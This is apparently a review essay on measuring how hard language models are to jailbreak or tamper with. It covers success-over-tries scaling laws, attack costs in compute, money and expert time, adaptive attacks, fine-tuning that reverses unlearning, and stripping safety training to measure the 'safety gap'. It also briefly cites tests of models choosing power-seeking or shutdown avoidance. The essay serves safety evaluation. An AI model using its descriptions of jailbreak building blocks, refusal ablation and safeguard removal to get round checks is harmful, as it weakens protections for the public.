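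share unbroken at N tries = share unbroken at n tries × (n/N)^α

For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.5, about 13% should remain after 1,000. In tests with three attacks on two models, they predicted success at 1,000 tries from 100 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the obvious method. (In one passage they describe a small α as a sign of fast-growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

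Which attack works best can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random rewriting did worse than a specially trained attack model on a single try, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. A ranking based on single tries could therefore lead a developer to defend against the wrong attack.

Researchers disagree about how far the power law extends. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show that it holds if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. If every request carries at least some minimum risk, as can happen under a strong attack, the share of requests still unbroken eventually falls exponentially. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no clean power law, because the exponent slowly rises with the number of tries. If so, the switch to an exponential could be a side effect of short test lists.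 Any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the curve falls exponentially at that request's rate. Biroli's experiments used small open models, so the question remains open for large ones. A rising exponent would mean that forecasts based on a fixed power law are too optimistic, which fits the underestimates that Hughes and colleagues saw.

### Results for recent models

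Some of the best public data on how failure grows with the number of attempts is about prompt injection. The table compares several published results with the rate we would expect if every test case were equally vulnerable. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

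| Model | Success on one try | Success within more tries | Expected if all cases were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | 38% at 10, 99% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | about 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | about 3% |

In every row, the measured rate grows more slowly than it would if all cases were equally hard, so the same mixture of easy and hard cases appears in newer models and in a different kind of attack. Only the last two rows can be compared directly, because they come from the same benchmark. In those rows, a single try at GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen tries at Opus 5. The setting also matters, since all 200 tries against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed.

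A later system card from Anthropic gives attack success rates of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 at 1, 10 and 15 tries. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 tries, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The rate at 15 tries depends on the set of attacks as well as the model. The same card gives 4.8% for Opus 5 at 15 tries, more than twice what Anthropic had reported before. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began running it with some of its filters switched on.

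In early 2026, few developers published failure rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from that spring and found that Anthropic broke down its prompt-injection results this way, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google and Meta gave no such breakdown. OpenAI later began reporting jailbreak results for several limits on attempts, which is a clear improvement.

### What zero failures prove

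As models improve, more tests end without a single failure. Suppose that n independent tries all come out safe. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 tries gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million tries without a failure.

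If a model doesn't fail in n attempts, its failure rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, another n attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A clean test therefore can't rule out that an attacker who repeats it will get through.

The bound also depends on what the tester counts. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 had no failures in 129 web-browsing scenarios with ten tries each. Tries at the same scenario resemble one another, so it is safer to divide 3 by the 129 scenarios, which gives a bound of 2.3%, than by all 1,290 tries, which gives 0.23%. Even the 2.3% bound assumes that the scenarios are a random draw from the situations of interest, and attackers don't choose their attacks at random. For an assistant that had survived 6,000 attacks, this rule of three gives a bound of 0.05% per attack, but as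 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) observed, that record doesn't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failures occurred. A tester can learn more by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure, which is the basis of the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

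The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the undesired behaviour. They can sample many answers and count how many show it. They can also choose one specific harmful answer and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its successive tokens. This second method needs less compute because it takes only one pass through the model, and it can measure probabilities of one in a billion, which sampling would never detect.

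Most of the danger lies in the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain worse ones. To predict how much worse, the researchers convert each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Higher probabilities get higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that at the top end of many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, they read off the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should exceed and convert it back to a probability.

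The straight line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in ten thousand. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Another factor of two thirds gives 6.1, or a probability of 0.2%, for the worst prompt in 10,000. One more gives 4.1, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts in which even the worst works only about once in ten thousand tries can therefore be used to predict that aet of 100,000 would contain one that works about once in sixty.

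The same line supports two other forecasts. One is the share of prompts that will exceed some chosen probability, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one failure when users send every prompt once, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the same formula as for k tries, but with a different p for each prompt. The total probability of failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one.

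For the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all settings. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had a larger average error, 2.4 powers of ten, and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

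Most of these results concern the probability of one exact answer, but a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

They also tried the method on models that misbehave without being asked to. They generated 100,000 sets of opening instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave each assistant multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no assistant in the small test had preferred the bad option, which is when a developer would need a forecast. Questionnaire answers may not predict how a model would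 act, but the experiment shows that the mathematics also applies when nobody is attacking the model.

### Where extrapolation breaks down

All these calculations assume that the future consists of more of the same, and the assumption can fail in either direction.

Attempts are often correlated. Hughes and colleagues found that repeating an unchanged request 500 times at temperature zero hardly helped, because the model kept giving much the same answer. Even at normal temperatures, success depends partly on the wording. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, but that is far above the typical chance for a new wording. Suppose that one wording in a hundred can work, and that it does so on 20% of tries. An attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings once each has an 86% chance of succeeding. One who tries ten wordings 100 times each has only about a 10% chance,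 because the ten probably include none that can work. Biroli therefore counts new wordings and repeated samples separately. He fitted a five-parameter model for each system on up to 100 wordings and used it to predict success rates for up to 10,000 wordings.

Users' requests also change over time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* drew its test prompts and its later prompts from the same source, and the later sets were at most a thousand times larger than the test set. A popular service handles billions of requests, and people start asking for new things as soon as a model can do them. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that their α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and judge, so both need to be refitted if any of these changes.

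Account bans work in the defender's favour. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that each failed try gets the account closed with probability d. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / [p + (1 − p)d]

If each try has a 0.001 chance of succeeding and a 0.01 chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban, whereas one with unlimited tries would eventually succeed. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 61%. Monitoring therefore limits attackers by how many accounts they can get, and replacing accounts takes money and effort. It can't protect a model that attackers can download and run themselves.

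The forecasts are least reliable for adaptive attacks, because an attacker who learns from each refusal doesn't have a fixed p. If p starts at 0.001 and doubles after every 100 tries, the chance of success within 500 tries is about 96%, compared with 39% if p stays the same. The first 100 tries would look identical in both cases. Biroli excludes such attacks from his model, and the misuse forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assume that attackers don't adapt. When a skilled person studies one model for weeks, the number of tries is a poor measure of effort, and hours or money are better.

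## What it costs to break a model's safeguards

Testers have measured the effort behind each attempt in computation, money and expert time. Each measure leaves out something that matters to a real attacker, and the same model can look easy to break by one measure and hard to break by another.

### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. A language model with N weights needs about 2 × N × L of them to process L tokens. A model with 8 billion weights that writes a 250-token answer therefore uses about 4 trillion, or 4 teraFLOPs (TFLOPs). The count doesn't depend on the chip, and researchers can add up the FLOPs from different activities, such as running the target, a second model that writes the attack, and the judge that checks each answer.

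The comparison covered three classes of attack. A template attack puts the request into one of several prewritten prompts that disguise it, chosen at random for each try. In a refinement attack, a second model reads the target's last answer and rewrites the prompt. A gradient attack needs access to the target's weights to calculate which small changes to the prompt would make compliance more likely. At every step it tests 128 such changes and keeps the best one, so a step takes far more compute than a step of the other two attacks.

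For each attack on each model, the researchers drew a risk-compute curve. The horizontal axis shows the average computation used per request, and the vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then. Suppose each try takes 5 TFLOPs and an attacker works through 100 harmful requests. Thirty succeed on the first try and another 25 on the second. The attacker has used one try on the first 30 requests and two on each of the other 70, an average of 8.5 TFLOPs per request, so the curve passes through 55% at that point.

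Two numbers summarise the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average amount of computation at which the attack has first succeeded on at least half of the requests, which is 8.5 TFLOPs in the example. If the attack never reaches half within the permitted number of tries, the value is infinite. Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation used, and is meant to express how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. The formula as printed would give a plain average of the risk, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they must include a further division by computation. Average efficiency is useful when compute to 50% risk is infinite. For example, neither the refinement attack nor the gradient attack reached 50% risk against one model, but the refinement attack was seven times as efficient.

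That model was a version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights that is available from each stage of training. The base version has had only pre-training. Supervised tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, preference tuning trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and a last stage rewards it for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, with a limit of ten tries per request.

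| Training stage | Template attack | Refinement attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| After supervised tuning | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| After preference tuning | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| After the last stage | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

Supervised tuning made the cheapest attack almost six times as expensive, but the later stages of training cut that cost by about half. The template attack succeeded within ten tries 50% of the time after supervised tuning and 90% of the time at the end. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers may have displaced careful refusals, but they did not test either explanation. A cost measured halfway through training can be out of date by the end, so developers should measure the version that users will get.

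The 52.4 is also a borderline figure. The attack's success rate after ten tries was almost exactly 50%, so with slightly worse luck this entry in the table would also have been "not reached". Summary numbers that depend on crossing a threshold tend to have this weakness, which is a reason to publish the whole curve.

Larger models take more computation to break, but how much more depends heavily on the attack. Among Qwen2.5 models, the gradient attack needed 20.0 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk on a model with half a billion weights and 399.7 on one with 7 billion, a 20-fold rise. The template attack needed 8.2 and 22.8, a 2.8-fold rise. Most of the 20-fold rise comes from the computation needed to run a larger model, because the larger model has 14 times as many weights and each pass through it takes 14 times as much computation. Success rates within ten tries were also lower on the larger model,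 falling from 99% to 73% for the gradient attack and from 99% to 94% for the template attack.

Extra safety training had mixed effects too. Additional reinforcement learning for safety on a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights slightly raised the computation needed for the template attack, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, and raised it from 31.3 to 44.8 for the refinement attack. But the gradient attack, which never reached 50% success on the ordinary version, did so on the retrained one with 189.0 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks in natural language, while gradient attacks find strings of tokens that no person would write. On the retrained version, the template attack needed about five times as much computation to elicit harassment as to elicit help with cybercrime.

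An attacker can also do most of the computation on a different model from the target. The researchers ran the gradient attack on a model with half a billion weights, then tried the resulting prompts on one with 8 billion, whose weights they treated as secret. The prompts worked on 15% of requests. As the search used more computation, that share rose quickly at first and then stopped rising.

The totals deserve more caution than the comparisons. The judge has 8 billion weights and reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict, which takes about 32 TFLOPs by the researchers' formula. That is over three times the 9.2 TFLOPs total in the table's first row, so the published totals can't include all the work that the method describes. The totals are also tiny in practical terms. A gradient run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics chip, or one to three minutes per request. If a chip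 rents for $1 an hour, each request costs at most five cents. That won't deter an attacker, so at this scale computation is useful for comparing models but not much use for measuring deterrence. The experiments covered only small open models and ten tries per request, and better-protected systems may cost far more to break.

### Money

Someone who attacks a hosted model pays by the token, not by the FLOP. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what such an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The work comes from FAR.AI, which tested the models in June and July 2026.

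The team collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. They include role-play framings, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text. A complete attack combines several blocks, and more than a hundred million combinations are valid. The team tested 1,500 of them. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced attacker assembled the other 500 by hand.

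Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests and all four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team used a three-stage funnel. The team scored each attack separately for each model and each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

1. The attack faces eight requests from the domain and has to succeed on at least four.
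2. It then faces 24 new requests and has to succeed on at least half.
3. Finally, it faces all 72 requests in the domain and has to succeed on at least 75%, or 54 of them.

An attack that passes the third stage in at least one domain counts as a universal jailbreak. The high threshold separates reusable attacks from lucky ones and keeps a few badly written requests from changing the result. The early stages save money and reject few effective attacks. With a perfect judge, an attack that works on 75% of requests has less than a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

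| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. But the two kinds of attack mostly did best against the same models and in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. Random search therefore seems useful for finding where a model is weak, but not for estimating how exposed it is to an experienced attacker.

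The $58 and $278 are simple averages: what the team spent on random attacks against the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes candidates in random order, drops the bad ones early and tests the promising ones thoroughly. The expected cost is roughly

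price per try × tries per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker first tries each candidate attack eight times. If at least half of those tries succeed, the attacker continues to 103 tries, the number needed to be reasonably confident that an attack with a true success rate of 85% clears the 75% threshold. The last factor accounts for how varied the jailbreaks are. Ten variants of one idea expose a model less than ten unrelated jailbreaks do, and an attacker searching at random takes longer to find the first of them.

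The estimated cost of breaking a model's safeguards depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24 by the simple average, $206 for the modelled attacker, and $954 for an attacker who gives every candidate the full 103 tries. The method also changes the order of the domains. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by the simple average, but for the modelled attacker it is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search succeeded. The order of the models stays the same under every method, so the leaderboard's ranking of models is more reliable than its dollar figures.

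When a search finds no universal candidate, Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to put a lower bound on how many candidates an attacker would need. If none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, then with 95% confidence no more than 3 in 1,000 of the whole pool are, so an attacker should expect to test at least 333 before finding one. If each try costs 40 cents, giving all 333 candidates 103 tries each would cost about $13,700, close to the published $14,200.

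An attacker who dropped each bad candidate after eight tries would pay only about $1,100 for the same search. Yet Timm and colleagues give $14,200 for both kinds of attacker, and for every model and domain in which they found nothing. The $14,200 is safer to treat as a rough limit on what their search could detect than as a price for any one model. Even $1,100 would be well above the $102 to $581 that the modelled attacker pays in the domains where Grok and Gemini failed, so there would still be a gap between the two pairs of models.

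Grading errors can make a jailbreak look less effective than it is. Three automated graders had to agree before an answer counted as a success. The team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 76%, and one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. In biology, the graders missed a third of the real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would be expected to score only 67%.

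This may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same graders passed ten such jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, all built by the expert. It also doesn't explain the clean results of the two strongest models. The hand check included 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, and the graders had missed no successes among them.

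All these prices cover only the work of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's software and collection of building blocks, which took a team of specialists to assemble. A beginner would have to build or obtain those tools first.

### Expert time

AISI measures effort by how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, it tested two systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well.

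Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time "a pretty rough metric". Luck is one reason. Suppose that two models are equally hard to break, and that an expert is as likely to succeed in any one minute as in any other. The chance that the second model takes at least r times as long as the first is then

1 / (1 + r)

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a gap that large would arise by luck only about 2% of the time, so the second system was very probably harder. But a single pair of timings isn't enough to establish that it was 40 times harder. A tenfold gap would arise by luck about 9% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

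The time needed to break a single model also varies with the kind of harm. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Models with downloadable weights have improved much less, because an attacker can retrain them and switch off any filters. These differences help explain why public accounts of jailbreaking conflict. A developer's report that a new model resists biological misuse for hours can be true even if someone on social media broke the same model in minutes by asking for something else.

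AISI found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their robustness to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies describes the trend as positive but small beside the 40-fold difference between the two systems, and attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in filters and training. Capability can also help an attacker, because a strong model may be able to decode a conversation that a weaker model monitoring it can't.

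AISI's later results are not obviously better for defenders. In 2026 its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

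Breaking the safeguards took seven hours in a 2025 test and six in a 2026 test, but these times can't show whether defences have stopped improving, because the tests covered different domains and the attackers had also improved. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Indian Express describes a reporter's visit to the team that spring, when its experts got past a refusal by having a custom algorithm send thousands of prompts. An hour of such an expert's work draws on a great deal of computation and years of earlier attacks. If the tools keep improving, a model that still takes six hours to break may have become considerably more robust.

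### Attacks that adapt

Two measurements of the same model can differ widely. FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks against GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, while AISI had already found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference, but the two teams also attacked in different ways.

FAR.AI used only static attacks, which are fixed before the test begins. Adaptive attacks change in response to the target's answers or the design of its defences. Timm and colleagues left them out because each one requires a long search against the live model, which would have been too expensive to repeat across thousands of combinations. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the models at the top of the leaderboard. Nasr and colleagues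 (2025), cited by Ehghaghi and colleagues, used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences with success rates above 90%, although most of the original tests had reported almost no failures.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that other attackers used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, and the article appeared five days after the leaderboard's launch. The article also mentions an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that worked only for a narrow range of cyber requests but led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its release. FAR.AI's test would not have counted a jailbreak that narrow.

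Developers can spend heavily on automated testing and still miss universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search for them automatically. At $1 an hour, that would cost $700,000, nearly 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200. According to the security company Penligent, AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that testers reported, but AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones.

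The search may still have been worthwhile, since OpenAI could fix whatever it found before outsiders looked. But the result shows that computation and expertise are not interchangeable. People find attacks that an automated search misses. In turn, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss unnatural but highly effective prompts that automated attacks find with access to a model's weights.

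When the attacker is an AI model, its success depends on how capable it is relative to the target, so an old attacker is a poor test of a new model. In the experiments on computation, for example, the refinement attack always used the same model with 7 billion weights to rewrite prompts. If a developer kept that attacker for several years, its success rate would probably fall with each new generation of targets, even if nobody improved the safeguards. Real attackers, however, can switch to better models as soon as they appear. To compare models fairly over time, developers would need to upgrade the test's attacker too, and report which one they used.

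This can be consistent with the weak correlation AISI found between capability and robustness. The attacks in that comparison came from people in an open competition, who could apply the same skill to every model. A more capable model may be harder for a weak AI attacker to break but only slightly harder for a determined person.

### What the price buys

A high price deters attackers only if they have no cheaper way to get the same help. FAR.AI argues that someone whom one model refuses will probably try another, so security depends on the model with the weakest safeguards that an attacker can access. On that view, making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not stop an attacker who can get what they need from Grok 4.5 for $58. The argument assumes that the cheaper model is capable enough to help. If only the most capable models can do the dangerous part of a task, the price depends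 on those models' safeguards.

The quality of the answers matters for the same reason. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this loss disappears as models become more capable. AISI reports that answers obtained with its universal jailbreaks are almost as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. However, the price of a jailbreak does not measure how much harm it can do, and Business Standard's *Explained* reports that an industry group has begun to rate the severity of jailbreaks.

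Making a model harder to break can also make it less useful. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but that they can hinder legitimate users. A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. A price for breaking a model is therefore easier to interpret when we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests.

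A model's safeguards can also suddenly become much easier to break. The first of AISI's two systems took only 10 minutes because someone had already found and published the weakness. Finding a jailbreak takes the first attacker effort, but others can then copy it with almost none until the developer fixes it. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but many offer no proper way to report one. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the maker of Grok about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

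## How much retraining removes safe behaviour

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change the model itself instead of searching for a jailbreak. Researchers call this tampering. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. An attacker can also delete some of the weights or alter the activations, which are the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next as it processes text.

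Fine-tuning proceeds in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights once. The number of steps is

examples × passes through the data ÷ examples per batch

so an attacker who goes through 64 examples twice, in batches of eight, takes 16 steps. Steps are easy to count but hard to compare, because one batch may hold a few sentences and another dozens of pages. Counting tokens solves that problem, and counting computation also allows for the size of the model. When an attacker alters activations directly, testers measure the size of the alteration.

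### Who can tamper with a model

Tampering is the main worry with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, and whoever runs it can switch off the filters. A closed model carries the same risk if someone steals its weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. The developers can screen the training data, but Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that attackers can design data that passes the screening and still makes the model harmful.

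Some tampering is accidental. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless records may weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

Tampering may also reveal weaknesses in models that attackers can reach only through prompts. Testers can't search all possible prompts, since there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. But every prompt works by changing the model's activations, so a tester who changes the activations or weights directly may expose a weakness before anyone finds the prompt that exploits it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry.

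### Unlearning under attack

Che and colleagues first studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They used eight methods to try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved the model at eight points during training with each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

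They then ran 11 attacks on every model. Five searched for a prompt that would raise accuracy on all the questions. The other six tampered with the model by altering activations at one of two depths, deleting weights, fine-tuning on harmless text, or using one of two versions of fine-tuning on biology papers.

A model that has forgotten everything would do well on a test of unlearning alone, so the researchers scored each method by

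(fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ largest possible fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy

where the largest possible fall takes the model down to guessing. Representation rerouting, which scrambles the activations that hazardous topics produce, lowered accuracy by 44 of a possible 45 points and general ability by about one. Its score is therefore 43/45, or 0.96. The table shows accuracy for the original model and four of the methods.

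| Model | Unlearning score | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 0 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering restored nearly all the knowledge that representation rerouting had seemed to erase when the model was tested only with prompts. Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, resisted tampering well, but it also made the model much worse, lowering its conversation score from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2.

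Che and colleagues report that 16 or fewer retraining steps were enough to reverse unlearning, although their list of settings includes some runs of 25 to 50 steps. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Those examples came from papers on non-hazardous biology, so the step probably uncovered knowledge the model still had.

### From tampering to prompts

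The 11 attacks had a lot in common. Che and colleagues put the results in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and looked for a small number of underlying scores that could reproduce it. Three scores per model accounted for 89% of the variation, whereas they would have needed nearly 11 if every attack exploited a separate weakness. The prompt attacks were especially alike, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between their results, so a tester who has run two of them learns little from a third. The results of tampering attacks varied more, so they gave more new information.

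The same analysis of nine models trained to refuse harmful requests gave 96%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways. The 65 unlearned models are also mostly successive versions of the same eight models.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI staff on the team also tried a private prompt attack that the colleagues who built the defences had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Developers could therefore use fine-tuning to estimate what an unknown prompt could achieve, and the estimate would be more likely to be too high than too low.

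Weaker forms of tampering can help predict how vulnerable a model is to prompt attacks. Deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text recovered less knowledge, but these attacks tended to work best on the models that were also most vulnerable to prompts. The researchers used the results of four other attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompt attack. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.83 when the four included tampering, up from 0.77 when they did not.

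The estimate can still be too low. On the models trained to refuse, fine-tuning beat the five ordinary prompt attacks in eight cases out of nine. The exception was a model deliberately trained to comply. But fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial attack that uses a conversation of several turns. Skilled attackers, whom developers have most reason to fear, also work this way, so the estimate is least dependable for them.

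For other models the estimate may be far too high. Fine-tuning raised the model with representation rerouting to 66%, while no prompt attack in the main experiment raised it above 28%. The 66% would show a developer who keeps the weights secret that the model still has the knowledge, but not how long it would take to find a prompt that elicits it, so tampering can't replace measurements of money and expert time.

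It is also unclear how widely the pattern holds, because all the models descend from one model with 8 billion weights and none had filters around it. After the researchers controlled for the models' ordinary WMDP-Bio scores, tampering results on WMDP-Bio were also mostly poor predictors of performance on a separate AISI biology test.

### The safety gap

For an open-weight model, the stripped version is one that attackers can really use. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Their software, which comes from FAR.AI, estimates each side of the gap as

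accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests the model answers. The software removes the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress an internal pattern associated with refusing.

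Most of the released Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while versions with their safety training removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion, and removing the safety training barely changed it. This suggests that the safety training had affected how often the models complied but not their knowledge.

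Suppose that stripping raised compliance from 5% to 95% at both sizes. As released, the small model would score 0.03 and the large one 0.04, so they would look equally safe. But the gap between the released and stripped scores would be about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this gap widened with size in both the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, while most released models scored below 0.05.

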